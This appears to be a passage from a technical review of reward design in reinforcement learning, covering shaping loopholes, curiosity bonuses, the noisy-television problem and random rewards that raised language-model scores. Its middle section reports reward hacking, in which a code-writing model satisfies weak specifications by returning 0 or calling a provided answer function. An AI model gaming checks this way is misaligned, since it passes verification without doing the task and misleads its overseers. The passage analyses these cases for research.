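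Agents built on the newest language models can pursue far more distant goals. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, which requires a long chain of steps through three worlds. The agents had no assigned roles and no game-specific plan. They wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and won after 27 hours. The agents received the goal as an instruction rather than a training reward, so the run isn't evidence about what a success-only reward can train. It shows how much depends on what the agent knows at the start, since an agent pressing random keys would never have reached the dragon.

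### Rewards for steps along the way

If success is too rare for an agent to learn from, a designer can add rewards for progress. Potential shaping is the safe way to do this because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the corridor, it gives 1.3 for the first step right and 0.4 for bumping into the wall, so even an agent that plans only one step ahead will move right.

The plain bonus of 1 for each step right made endless shuttling worth more than finishing, 5.26 against 4.17, but a smaller bonus would have been safe. With a bonus of b, an agent in cell 3 gets b + 1 for finishing. Stepping back and forth forever is worth

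0.9b/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74b,

so the best policy still finishes as long as b is below about 0.27. If the discount is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the limit falls to about 0.02, because a more patient agent puts a higher value on an endless supply of bonuses. A designer who tunes the bonus with a short-sighted agent could easily miss this.

Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent received a bonus for riding toward the goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles. On a circle with a radius of 30 meters, each lap brings the agent about 60 meters closer to a distant goal and then takes it 60 meters back, so it gets credit for 60 meters of progress without making any. If the goal were a kilometer away, 17 laps would earn about as much as riding all the way there. Penalizing retreat at the same rate would have given each lap a net reward of zero, apart from the effect of discounting.

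Rewards for progress can fail even without such a loophole. Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the success-only reward for their robot with several rewards based on the distance between the object and the target. Some of these rewarded reductions in distance and penalized increases. No policy trained on any of them solved any of the three tasks, with or without hindsight experience replay. One possible reason is that getting the box a little closer on average is a different goal from having it within a few centimeters of the target at the end. Another possible reason is that an untrained agent usually knocks the box the wrong way and is penalized. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box.

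Rewarding a robot for reducing its distance to a goal can also train the wrong behavior. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a household robot that earns reward for getting closer to a coffee machine and ends up in a dead end, because the straight line to the machine isn't a usable route. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) likewise warns that shaped rewards may bias a policy toward worse behavior, and it uses a success-only reward with hindsight replay instead. When OpenAI released simulated robot tasks with both shaped and sparse rewards, it encouraged researchers to use the sparse versions, which it considered more realistic for robotics.

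These failures don't rule out all shaping, because Andrychowicz and colleagues tried only simple formulas. They note that successful rewards for such tasks tend to be more complicated. One earlier team, for example, trained a robot to stack bricks with a cost made of five carefully weighted terms. Andrychowicz and colleagues object that writing such a reward takes a lot of knowledge about the task, and in some cases may be little easier than programming the behavior directly.

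### The case for blaming the learner

Someone who judges a reward by its match to the designer's objective can accept all of these failures and deny that any of them counts against the reward. Hindsight replay changed the learner but not the robot arm's success-only reward. On this view, a designer should keep the exact reward and improve the exploration, the starting policy or the training data.

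Pretrained language models provide the most important evidence for this reply. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its work on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. To train a precursor called R1-Zero, the company rewarded a pretrained model for correct final answers and for laying out its reasoning in the required format, but not for good intermediate steps. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong high school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

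The starting success rate matters as much as the final one because it determines how often the reward provides a signal. A model that solves each problem 15.6% of the time gets a signal from about 74% of groups of eight attempts, compared with 0.8% for the model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Pretraining had already made correct answers common enough for the reward to select them, whereas the DQN in Montezuma's Revenge found too few rewards to learn from.

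Tan tested how far this extends when correct answers are scarce. He trained a language model with seven billion parameters to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks whether a program provably meets its formal specification. The reward had three stages:

- 1 if the program compiled and the verifier accepted it
- 0.1 if it compiled but the verifier rejected it
- 0 otherwise, including when the model altered the specification or switched off the check

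The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 and ended at 0.539. Tan concludes that the verifier's signal was not too sparse to train on. But the starting average of 0.022 could mean that 2.2% of the programs passed, or that none passed and 22% compiled.

The 0.1 probably mattered more than its size suggests. If one answer in a group of eight compiles and the others don't, it gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as a fully verified program would get in a group of failures, because the advantage is divided by the group's standard deviation, which is also ten times smaller. If another answer in the group passes the verifier, the one that merely compiles gets a slightly negative advantage, −0.1. The staged reward therefore pushes the model toward programs that compile and mostly stops doing so once some of them pass. On problems where nothing ever passes, it keeps rewarding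 empty but well-formed programs, and Tan found that the model converged on such templates.

Much of the rise to 0.581 came from weak specifications. One task asked for a program to solve a packing problem, but its specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. In both cases the reward matched the specification perfectly but the designer's objective badly.

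Tan then filtered a larger collection of tasks and kept 1,149 whose specifications were reasonably faithful and hard to exploit. On these tasks, the same kind of reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097. Reward on the training tasks also fell, so overfitting probably doesn't explain the drop. The more faithful reward was harder to learn from, as those who judge a reward function by the behavior it trains would expect.

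In a later run, the model solved 31.1% of the filtered tasks, up from 5.4%. It had four attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure, but the run also used a larger model, a different reward, and a different training system. Of the 90 successes in a sample of held-out attempts, 87 came on the first try, so repairing errors contributed little directly. Tan therefore treats the gain as a promising result for the whole setup, not as a measure of the feedback's effect.

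### Telling a bad reward from a bad learner

To find out whether the reward or the learner caused the failure, a researcher can train at least two learners on each of two rewards, give every combination the same amount of training, and judge every policy by how often it completes the task. Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot experiments come close to this design.

| Reward | DDPG alone | DDPG with hindsight replay |
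|---|---|---|
| Success only | Solved none of the three tasks | Solved all three almost perfectly |
| Based on distance to the target | Solved none | Solved none |

The top row shows that the success-only reward can train the task, since changing the learner was enough to make it work. The bottom row is harder to interpret, because both learners failed but a third might have succeeded.

A second test is to start training from a policy that can already do the task. If the policy stays good or improves, the reward supports the right behavior, and the difficulty was finding that behavior from scratch. If the policy gets worse, either the reward favors something else or the learner's updates are unstable. Training the same policy on a reward already known to work would show which.

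A direct comparison of this kind could extend Tan's experiments. Before any training, a researcher would sample a few thousand answers to each filtered task to see how often the model succeeds. If all 3,000 attempts at a task failed, the researcher could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about one in 1,000. The researcher would then train one copy of the model on a success-only reward of 1 or 0 and another on the staged reward, using the same tasks and number of samples, and repeat both runs from a copy first trained on verified programs. If the success-only reward failed from the original model but worked from the better-prepared one, the problem was the starting policy. If it failed from both while the staged reward worked, it would be a bad reward for this model even if it stated the task exactly.

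## Curiosity and novelty bonuses that train useful behavior without a task reward

A reward given only for success can match the task exactly and still fail to train the agent. Intrinsic rewards, by contrast, contain no information about the task. They reward novelty, surprise or learning itself, yet agents trained only on them have learned to play video games.

Designers usually add an intrinsic reward to a task reward:

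r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic,

where β sets the weight of the bonus. Leaving out r_task altogether is a harder test, because any skill the agent then acquires comes from a reward that ignores the designer's objective.

### Three kinds of bonus

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s, the bonus is β/√N(s). With β = 0.05, the bonus is 0.05 on the first visit, 0.025 on the fourth and 0.0005 on the 10,000th.

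Plain counting fails in video games because an agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They trained a model that gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. The pseudo-count is

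N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If seeing a screen once more greatly raises the probability the model assigns to it, the screen was unfamiliar and N̂ is small. For example, if the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297, then N̂ = 0.02 × 0.9703/0.0097, or about 2, as if the agent had seen the screen twice before. The bonus is 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01). It is 0.035 in this example, 0.029 on the next visit and 0.5 for a screen unlike anything the model has seen. An agent trained on the game's score plus this bonus learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

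A second kind of bonus rewards surprise. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) train one network to work out which action the agent took from the screens before and after it. To do this, the network has to summarize each screen s as a list of features φ(s) that reflect the agent's actions, and it has no reason to include such things as leaves moving in the wind. A second network predicts the features of the next screen from the current features and the action. The reward is its error,

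r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η is a scaling factor. Take η = 1 and a single feature that turns out to be 1 when the network predicted 0. The reward is 0.5. If one training step moves the prediction halfway to the right answer, the same event is worth 0.125 the next time and 0.031 the time after that.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use an easier prediction problem. They fill a network f with random weights and never train it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce its output for each screen x, and the bonus is the remaining error,

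r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

If f outputs (0.6, −0.2) for a new screen and f̂ outputs (0, 0), the bonus is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. After a training step that halves the gap, the bonus is 0.10. The output of f is arbitrary, but f̂ predicts it accurately only for screens similar to those it has trained on, so the error measures novelty.

An agent trained on this bonus without the game's score consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and found 21 in one run. In the best setting, four of five runs reached 6,700 points at some point, well above the human average. They didn't keep scoring at that level, because picking up a key eventually stops being novel. When Burda and colleagues added the bonus to the game's score, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same kind of learner without a bonus.

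Some of the apparent progress from one bonus to the next came from better learning algorithms. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm, and the older pseudo-counts matched the newer methods on Montezuma's Revenge, reaching 5,000 points.

### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

The broadest test of curiosity alone is *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018). They rewarded agents for prediction error in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong, and two versions of a 3D maze. They used game scores to evaluate the agents but not to train them.

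They also removed a subtler source of information about the task, the signal that an episode has ended. Most learners get this signal, and in many games it comes when the player dies. If every step earns a positive reward and death stops the rewards, the agent learns to stay alive whatever the rewards are for. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a flat reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to train a high-scoring agent. Burda and colleagues therefore treated death as an ordinary transition to the game's opening scene, after which the agent could keep earning rewards.

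They compared four ways of representing the screen. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Features from an untrained random network worked well, as did the features Pathak and colleagues used, which reflect the agent's actions.

| Environment | What the researchers measured | Result with curiosity alone |
|---|---|---|
| 48 Atari games | Game score | Higher than random play in 75% of games with action-based features and 70% with random features |
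| Super Mario Bros. | Levels reached | 11 levels, with secret rooms found and bosses defeated |
| Robot juggling two balls | Number of bounces | Learned to intercept and hit the balls |
| Four-legged robot | Movement on video | Something like walking |
| Pong, with one agent playing both sides | Length of the game | Rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator |

The maze experiments combined curiosity with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which was in the room farthest from the start. The agent never found the goal with that reward alone, but it usually learned to reach it every time when curiosity was added.

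Beating random play is a weak test, although in some games the curious agents scored comparably to agents trained on the score itself. Still, if curiosity had nothing to do with scoring and each game were a coin toss, the agents would beat random play in 36 or more of 48 games less than once in 1,000 tries.

In other games, curiosity did not help or even lowered the score. The agents failed to beat random play in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, and in a few games they seemed almost to be minimizing the score. In ordinary Pong, against the computer, games grew longer while the score stopped improving, because the agent was keeping the ball in play instead of winning points.

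The learner mattered here as well. In the 2017 experiments, Pathak and colleagues' agent got a little over 30% of the way through the first level of Super Mario Bros. Crossing a pit 38% of the way through took 15 to 20 precise key presses, and an agent that had never crossed it got no sign of anything on the other side. The agent that reached 11 levels used a similar reward but a different learning algorithm, much longer training and 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel.

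### Why novelty went with progress

Pathak and colleagues offer an explanation for how their agent learned to dodge and kill enemies without being rewarded for it. An agent that dies sees only a small part of the game and soon learns to predict it. To keep earning curiosity rewards, it has to survive long enough to reach somewhere new.

The count-based bonus shows the size of the effect. Suppose an agent has seen each of the first ten scenes of a level 10,000 times. If it dies in the tenth, it has to replay all ten for a bonus of 0.0005 each, or 0.005 in total. If it survives, it gets 0.05 for reaching the eleventh. An agent that dies therefore misses most of the bonus it could have received, even though the reward has no term for death.

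Similarly, each brick that disappears in Breakout leaves a less familiar pattern, while losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange their games so that players who do well keep seeing new things. If so, a reward for novelty can train an agent to play as the designer intended, even though the reward doesn't specify the game's goals.

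Pong fits this explanation because a high score and novelty require different play. Winning a point ends the rally and resets the ball, while a long rally keeps producing new positions.

### The noisy television

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in the early 1990s and also described how it could fail. An agent watching white noise on a television can never predict the next image, so its error stays high and the reward gives it no reason to look away.

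For example, the feature could be the result of a coin toss, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so with η = 1 every toss earns 0.125 however long the agent trains. If the coin is in cell 0 of the five-cell corridor, with the usual reward of 1 in cell 4 and a discount of 0.9, tossing it forever is worth 0.125/(1 − 0.9) = 1.25, while walking to the goal is worth 0.729. Giving curiosity a weight of 0.01 would make walking to the goal the best policy again. But until the agent finds the goal, the coin is its only lasting source of reward, whatever the weight.

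Researchers have tested how random images affect curious agents. Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the screen in a 3D maze with white noise, and their agent still learned to reach the goal every time, while an agent that predicted pixels struggled. Their agent's features could leave out the noise because its actions had no effect on the noise. Burda and colleagues then put a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel to a random image, so the noise did depend on the agent's actions. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

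The same failure appeared in Montezuma's Revenge without an added television. Researchers often make the game less predictable by having it repeat the player's previous action at random. When Burda and colleagues rewarded prediction error in this version, the agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. No one could predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary, so the error never went away. This agent averaged 400 points even though it also received the game's score as a reward. Random network distillation avoids this problem because its target depends only on the current screen, and both rooms soon become familiar. It could still reward watching a television that shows a different image every time, because each screen would be new.

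Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still describe the noisy television as an open problem. Their solution is an old idea, also due to Schmidhuber, of rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of error:

r = (expected log error before the latest update) − (log error after it).

If an update cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.25, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. For the coin, the squared error is 0.25 before and after the update, so the reward is 0. The hard part is estimating the old error efficiently, and Hou and colleagues train a separate network to do it.

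They tested several bonuses on Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent explored.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with action-based features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
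| Disagreement among several prediction networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The learning progress bonus held up best under noise, though its lead over the disagreement bonus is within the spread of five runs. Without noise, it led to less exploration than some of the other bonuses. In a noisy version of the Atari game Space Invaders, an agent rewarded for learning progress lost 3.9% of its score, while the method that scored best in the normal game lost its entire score.

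Rewarding an agent for learning progress stops it from being drawn to pure noise, but the reward is still not tied to the task. If a television showed a long film that the agent could gradually learn to predict, the agent would keep watching for as long as its predictions improved.

### Novelty bonuses for language models

Recent work mostly adds novelty bonuses to a reward for correct answers, so it tests curiosity as a supplement. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first grouped a model's answers by content and counted the answers in each group, but most fell into the same few groups, so the counts were of little use. They then rewarded answers to which the model assigned low probability, using the average of −log π over the words, where π is the probability the model gave each word. The bonus could not exceed a fixed fraction of the correctness reward, which kept the model from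 earning more by writing improbable nonsense. With this bonus and a second one based on disagreement among value estimates, scores on competition mathematics rose by about 3 points.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, got a less favorable result with random network distillation. They applied it to a language model's internal activations and gave the bonus only to correct answers. Giving it to all answers had made training unstable, because the model could raise its reward by "generating novel garbage". The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

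| Training | One attempt | Best of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| Reward for correctness | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| Correctness plus novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| Novelty bonus in a separate explorer model | 51.8% | 83.0% |

Adding the bonus directly also made the model slightly worse than the starting model at general knowledge, logic and instruction following. The correctness reward covered only mathematics, so training did not correct these losses. For the last row, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model with the bonus and kept only its short, correct solutions. They trained the final model on these solutions, then on correctness alone. The whole procedure used the same number of reinforcement learning updates as the other two methods.

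The contrast between Atari and language models supports the explanation by correlation. In many Atari games, failure leads back to familiar scenes, but a language model can write endless wrong answers that are all unfamiliar, so novelty by itself does not favor good ones. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that incoherent text can inflate some novelty scores and notes that nobody has compared the bonuses on a shared benchmark.

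*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) comes closer to training without a task reward. It rewards a model for reasoning that leads consistently to the same answer, and adds a curiosity term that rewards unlikely steps so that the model's attempts don't become too similar. Because consistency stands in for correctness, the method does not test curiosity alone.

For agents that use language models, "curiosity" often refers to something other than a training reward. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), for example, an agent that operates a phone looks up information when it is uncertain about an unfamiliar app. In the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) would reserve the word for agents that predict how their environment will respond, learn from the result, choose actions that should improve their predictions,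 and retain what they learn. An agent studying a new material, for example, would run the experiment that best separated its competing hypotheses. They argue that current agents mostly vary what they sample, and they criticize bonuses like the one in *CDE* for measuring the novelty of a model's own output rather than how the world responds to it.

### Environments that would tell the two readings apart

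Judged by the behavior it trained, curiosity was a good reward in most of the Atari games. It was also convenient, because Burda and colleagues used the same formula in every environment, whereas the rewards for opening boxes were found by a search guided by the task score.

Judged by its match to the designer's objective, the curiosity reward was wrong even where it worked, and it succeeded through a correlation with good play that the game designers had built in. The reward also changes as the agent learns. Once the agent can predict a game perfectly, every transition earns zero, and the reward no longer favors good play over bad. Pathak and colleagues saw something like this when they moved an agent trained on the first level of Super Mario Bros. to the third. It covered an average distance of 319 without further training, but only 97 after further training on curiosity. The agent had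 reached a point it couldn't get past, and because everything before that point was familiar, it earned almost no reward and its skills decayed.

A bonus that doesn't fade causes a different problem. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that it can pull the final policy away from the best one. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with random network distillation often collected all the points they had learned to get, then kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, probably because such dangerous moments were still rare in their experience.

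A purely curious agent never receives the score, so a researcher can change the scoring rule without changing the agent. The Pong agent looks skilled if the score is rally length and mediocre if it is points won. This counts against the idea that curiosity is a good reward in general, but someone can judge rewards by results without holding that idea. The optimal reward problem defines a good reward for a particular score and set of environments, so the best reward may be different for a different score.

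The two readings lead to different expectations about new environments. Someone who relies on the Atari results alone would expect curiosity to keep working in similar games, while someone who attributes those results to the correlation between novelty and progress would expect it to fail wherever that correlation is absent. Testing this requires pairs of environments with the same task, actions and score, in which only the source of novelty differs. *CIG* (2026) describes pairs that differ only in whether a designated action fills part of the screen with unpredictable images.

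Adding a television tests only one way of breaking the link. A more direct test would change what happens after death. In one version of a game, dying would return the agent to the opening scene, as usual. In the other, dying would take the agent to a new scene, and progress would lead only through copies of familiar rooms. If the link explains the Atari results, a curious agent should learn to survive in the first version and to die as quickly as possible in the second.

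## Random and incorrect rewards that raised language models' scores

A curiosity reward ignores the task but still depends on what the agent does. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model by tossing a coin to decide whether each answer earned a reward. The model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points.

### Five rewards for the same model

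Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of 16 answers per problem. They compared five rules for giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
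| Incorrect | it matches the most common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a fair coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box meant for the final answer | 13.8 |

Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random also led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. Rewarding no answers had no effect, because every advantage was then zero.

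Other models responded differently. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with the four rewards other than the random one. OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, made large gains only with correct rewards and changed little with the random, format and incorrect ones. Llama models, from Meta, improved little or got worse with those three.

The effect of the rewards also depended on the test. On a 2024 mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 competition, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other four kinds of reward changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

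### A habit the model already had

Shao and colleagues think training drew out something the model had learned in pretraining. Their main example is what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program and then predicts its output, since it cannot run code. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others.

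Training on random rewards raised the share of responses containing Python code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy had not changed either for responses with code or for those without it, that shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. Other changes, such as less repetition, may account for some of the rest.

The team also directly changed the model's habit of reasoning in code. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training, while the same sentence lowered a Llama model's score by 21.6 points. When the team gave the format reward only to answers without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. The incorrect reward still improved the model under that restriction, so code reasoning can't fully explain the gains.

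One OLMo2 model, by contrast, wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without. The format reward made this model worse, but combining it with a ban on Python improved the model by 8.9 points. In both models, the effect of a reward depended on which habits it encouraged and how well those habits already worked.

### How a coin toss could favor some answers

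Elicitation explains what the model learned but not how random rewards selected it. GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so it penalizes the answers that go unrewarded. Because the rewards are random, if most rewarded answers are right, most penalized ones are too. When coin flips reward eight of 16 answers, those eight get an advantage of about 1 and the others about −1, whatever they contain. Each update still moves the weights, but the average push is zero.

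Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping breaks this balance. GRPO makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping limits how far they can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). Once a token is more than 1.2 times as likely as when the batch began, clipping blocks updates that would raise its probability further but allows those that would lower it. Below 0.8 times, it does the reverse. With random rewards, clipping therefore tends to pull probabilities back to where they started.

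Clipping's downward pull is weaker for tokens that were already likely. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before clipping pulled it down, which is impossible, but a token with a probability of 0.02 has to reach only 0.024. Clipping therefore holds down the probabilities of unlikely tokens while letting those of likely tokens keep rising, so the model increasingly favors what it already tends to write. In the team's experiments, random rewards reliably raised the score only with clipping. Without it, some runs improved and others got worse.

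In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite with the same model. It often improved in their runs without clipping and got worse in some runs with clipping. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ordinary part averages to zero and the correction may not. Over n answers, random noise grows in proportion to √n and a steady bias grows in proportion to n, so a bias one seventeenth as large would overtake the noise after about 300 answers. Training uses many thousands. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence that the model doesn't need clipping to improve.

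Chen and colleagues also found that training with clipping made the model's answers less varied, while training without it made them more varied. Accuracy could rise in either case, so the model wasn't improving simply by becoming more certain.

They argue instead that stronger models benefit more. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before its training became unstable and its score collapsed. This shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen. To explain it, they calculate how much useful signal is lost when a coin replaces the grader. If c of the G answers in a group are right, the average loss is

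c(G − c)/G.

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when either 14 or only two are right. In every case, it equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have given. Chen and colleagues add that when a model is mostly right, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers. Their analysis helps explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but it doesn't identify anything that would raise those scores.

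### Test questions in the training data

Random rewards may have helped the model recall answers it had memorized. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. From that part alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions word for word.

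Wu and colleagues then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined performance. The comparison between correct and random rewards is imperfect because the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses, while the random one was all or nothing.

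In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization inside the network. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, it got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 questions but worse at predicting the full text of question and answer. This did not happen on LiveMathBench or in a Llama model. The researchers also copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, and traced the recall of answers to layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening particular units there raised or lowered the model's performance on leaked questions.

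This is good evidence that the model can recall leaked answers and that training made it do so more. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from recall, because Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked. Scores on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to lay out its answers better.

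Leakage and clipping could also work together. If the model has memorized an answer, the answer's tokens are already likely, and clipping lets likely tokens become even more likely. Wu and colleagues explain the gains on MATH-500 this way.

### A starting score that was too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including the one by Shao and colleagues. Most reported lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardized evaluations had found. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when the untrained model was measured properly. Better prompts, answer parsing and sampling settings could have produced the same improvement without training.

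Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original work, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, to 68.8%. The model scored 70.8% after training on random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template lowers the model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restores the score it gets without the template.

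Sampling settings can affect scores as much. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on grade-school word problems. Before training, the model scored 21.4% when it sampled its answers and 42.3% when it always chose the most likely token.

A low starting score makes the improvement from random rewards less impressive, but it doesn't explain how those rewards taught the model to cope with a bad prompt. Correct rewards probably taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B something more, since they raised its score to 78.5%, well above its score with the irrelevant prompt. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models don't necessarily reflect a real improvement in capability.

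### Random rewards at successive stages of pretraining

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested how the effect develops by taking versions of one model, OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in pretraining and training them on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Neither correct nor random rewards helped the early versions. The version from the end of pretraining started at 2.5%, and correct rewards raised its score by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards raised it by 4.3.

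Random rewards produced large gains only in versions of the model from mid-training, a later stage that uses a smaller, curated mix of high-quality and task-focused text. Five billion tokens into that stage, random rewards raised the score by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Most of this gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 mid-training versions, the average change ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. This variation may explain why Shao and colleagues saw so little effect in OLMo2.

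Because the problems were new, memorized test questions can't fully explain these gains. Mao and colleagues also tested whether stronger models benefit because they write better answers. They trained the last pretraining version and the first mid-training version on the same answers with the same random rewards. The mid-training version gained 13.7 points from its own answers and 4.5 from the pretraining version's. The pretraining version gained 2.9 points from the mid-training version's answers and 0.6 from its own. The gains therefore depended on the starting weights as well as the quality of the answers.

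In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer. In the best of 32 runs with random rewards, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the prompt contained only random tokens, the score never exceeded 23%. The model had no problems to solve during training in either case, so the instruction must have prompted some useful way of answering that training could strengthen. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be superficial, such as producing correct answers more reliably.

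Elicitation is the general explanation best supported by these experiments, though leaked questions and low starting scores also added to the gains on MATH-500. It is less clear how random rewards strengthen useful habits. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, calls the explanation an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### Comparing a reward with a coin toss

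Training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, 7.7 points more than training with random rewards did. Someone who judges rewards by their results would still choose the correct reward, since it trained the best policy. But they would be wrong to attribute the whole 29.1-point gain to the content of the reward.

Hou's main experiment is hard to interpret for the same reason. Exact grading raised the one-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 44.4%. Rewarding format alone raised it to 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in another, or 30% and 16% of the gain from exact grading. Hou did not train the model on random rewards, so we can't tell whether rewarding the format helped or whether random rewards would have worked as well. Hou also reports mistakenly using the training reward to evaluate the model early on, which made accuracy in the format-only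 runs appear to be nearly 100%.

Supporters of the fidelity standard can see these results as examples of the false positives they warn about, in which a flawed reward appears to work. The correct reward also worked most consistently across model families and on new problems. But fidelity did not predict the results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the incorrect reward beat the format reward even though a designer wants correctly formatted answers and doesn't want wrong ones. A coin toss and a constant reward of zero also rank all policies equally, so the STARC distance between them would be zero, but only the coin toss changed the model.

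A fair test of a new reward would train models from at least two families on it, with a random reward for comparison and a correct one if available. The test problems should be newer than the models' pretraining data, and the untrained models should get their best prompt and the same sampling settings as the trained ones. Each comparison also needs several runs. For one version of OLMo-2, scores rose sharply in only half of the random-reward runs, so a researcher who did a single run would have had about an even chance of missing the effect.

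## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better language model

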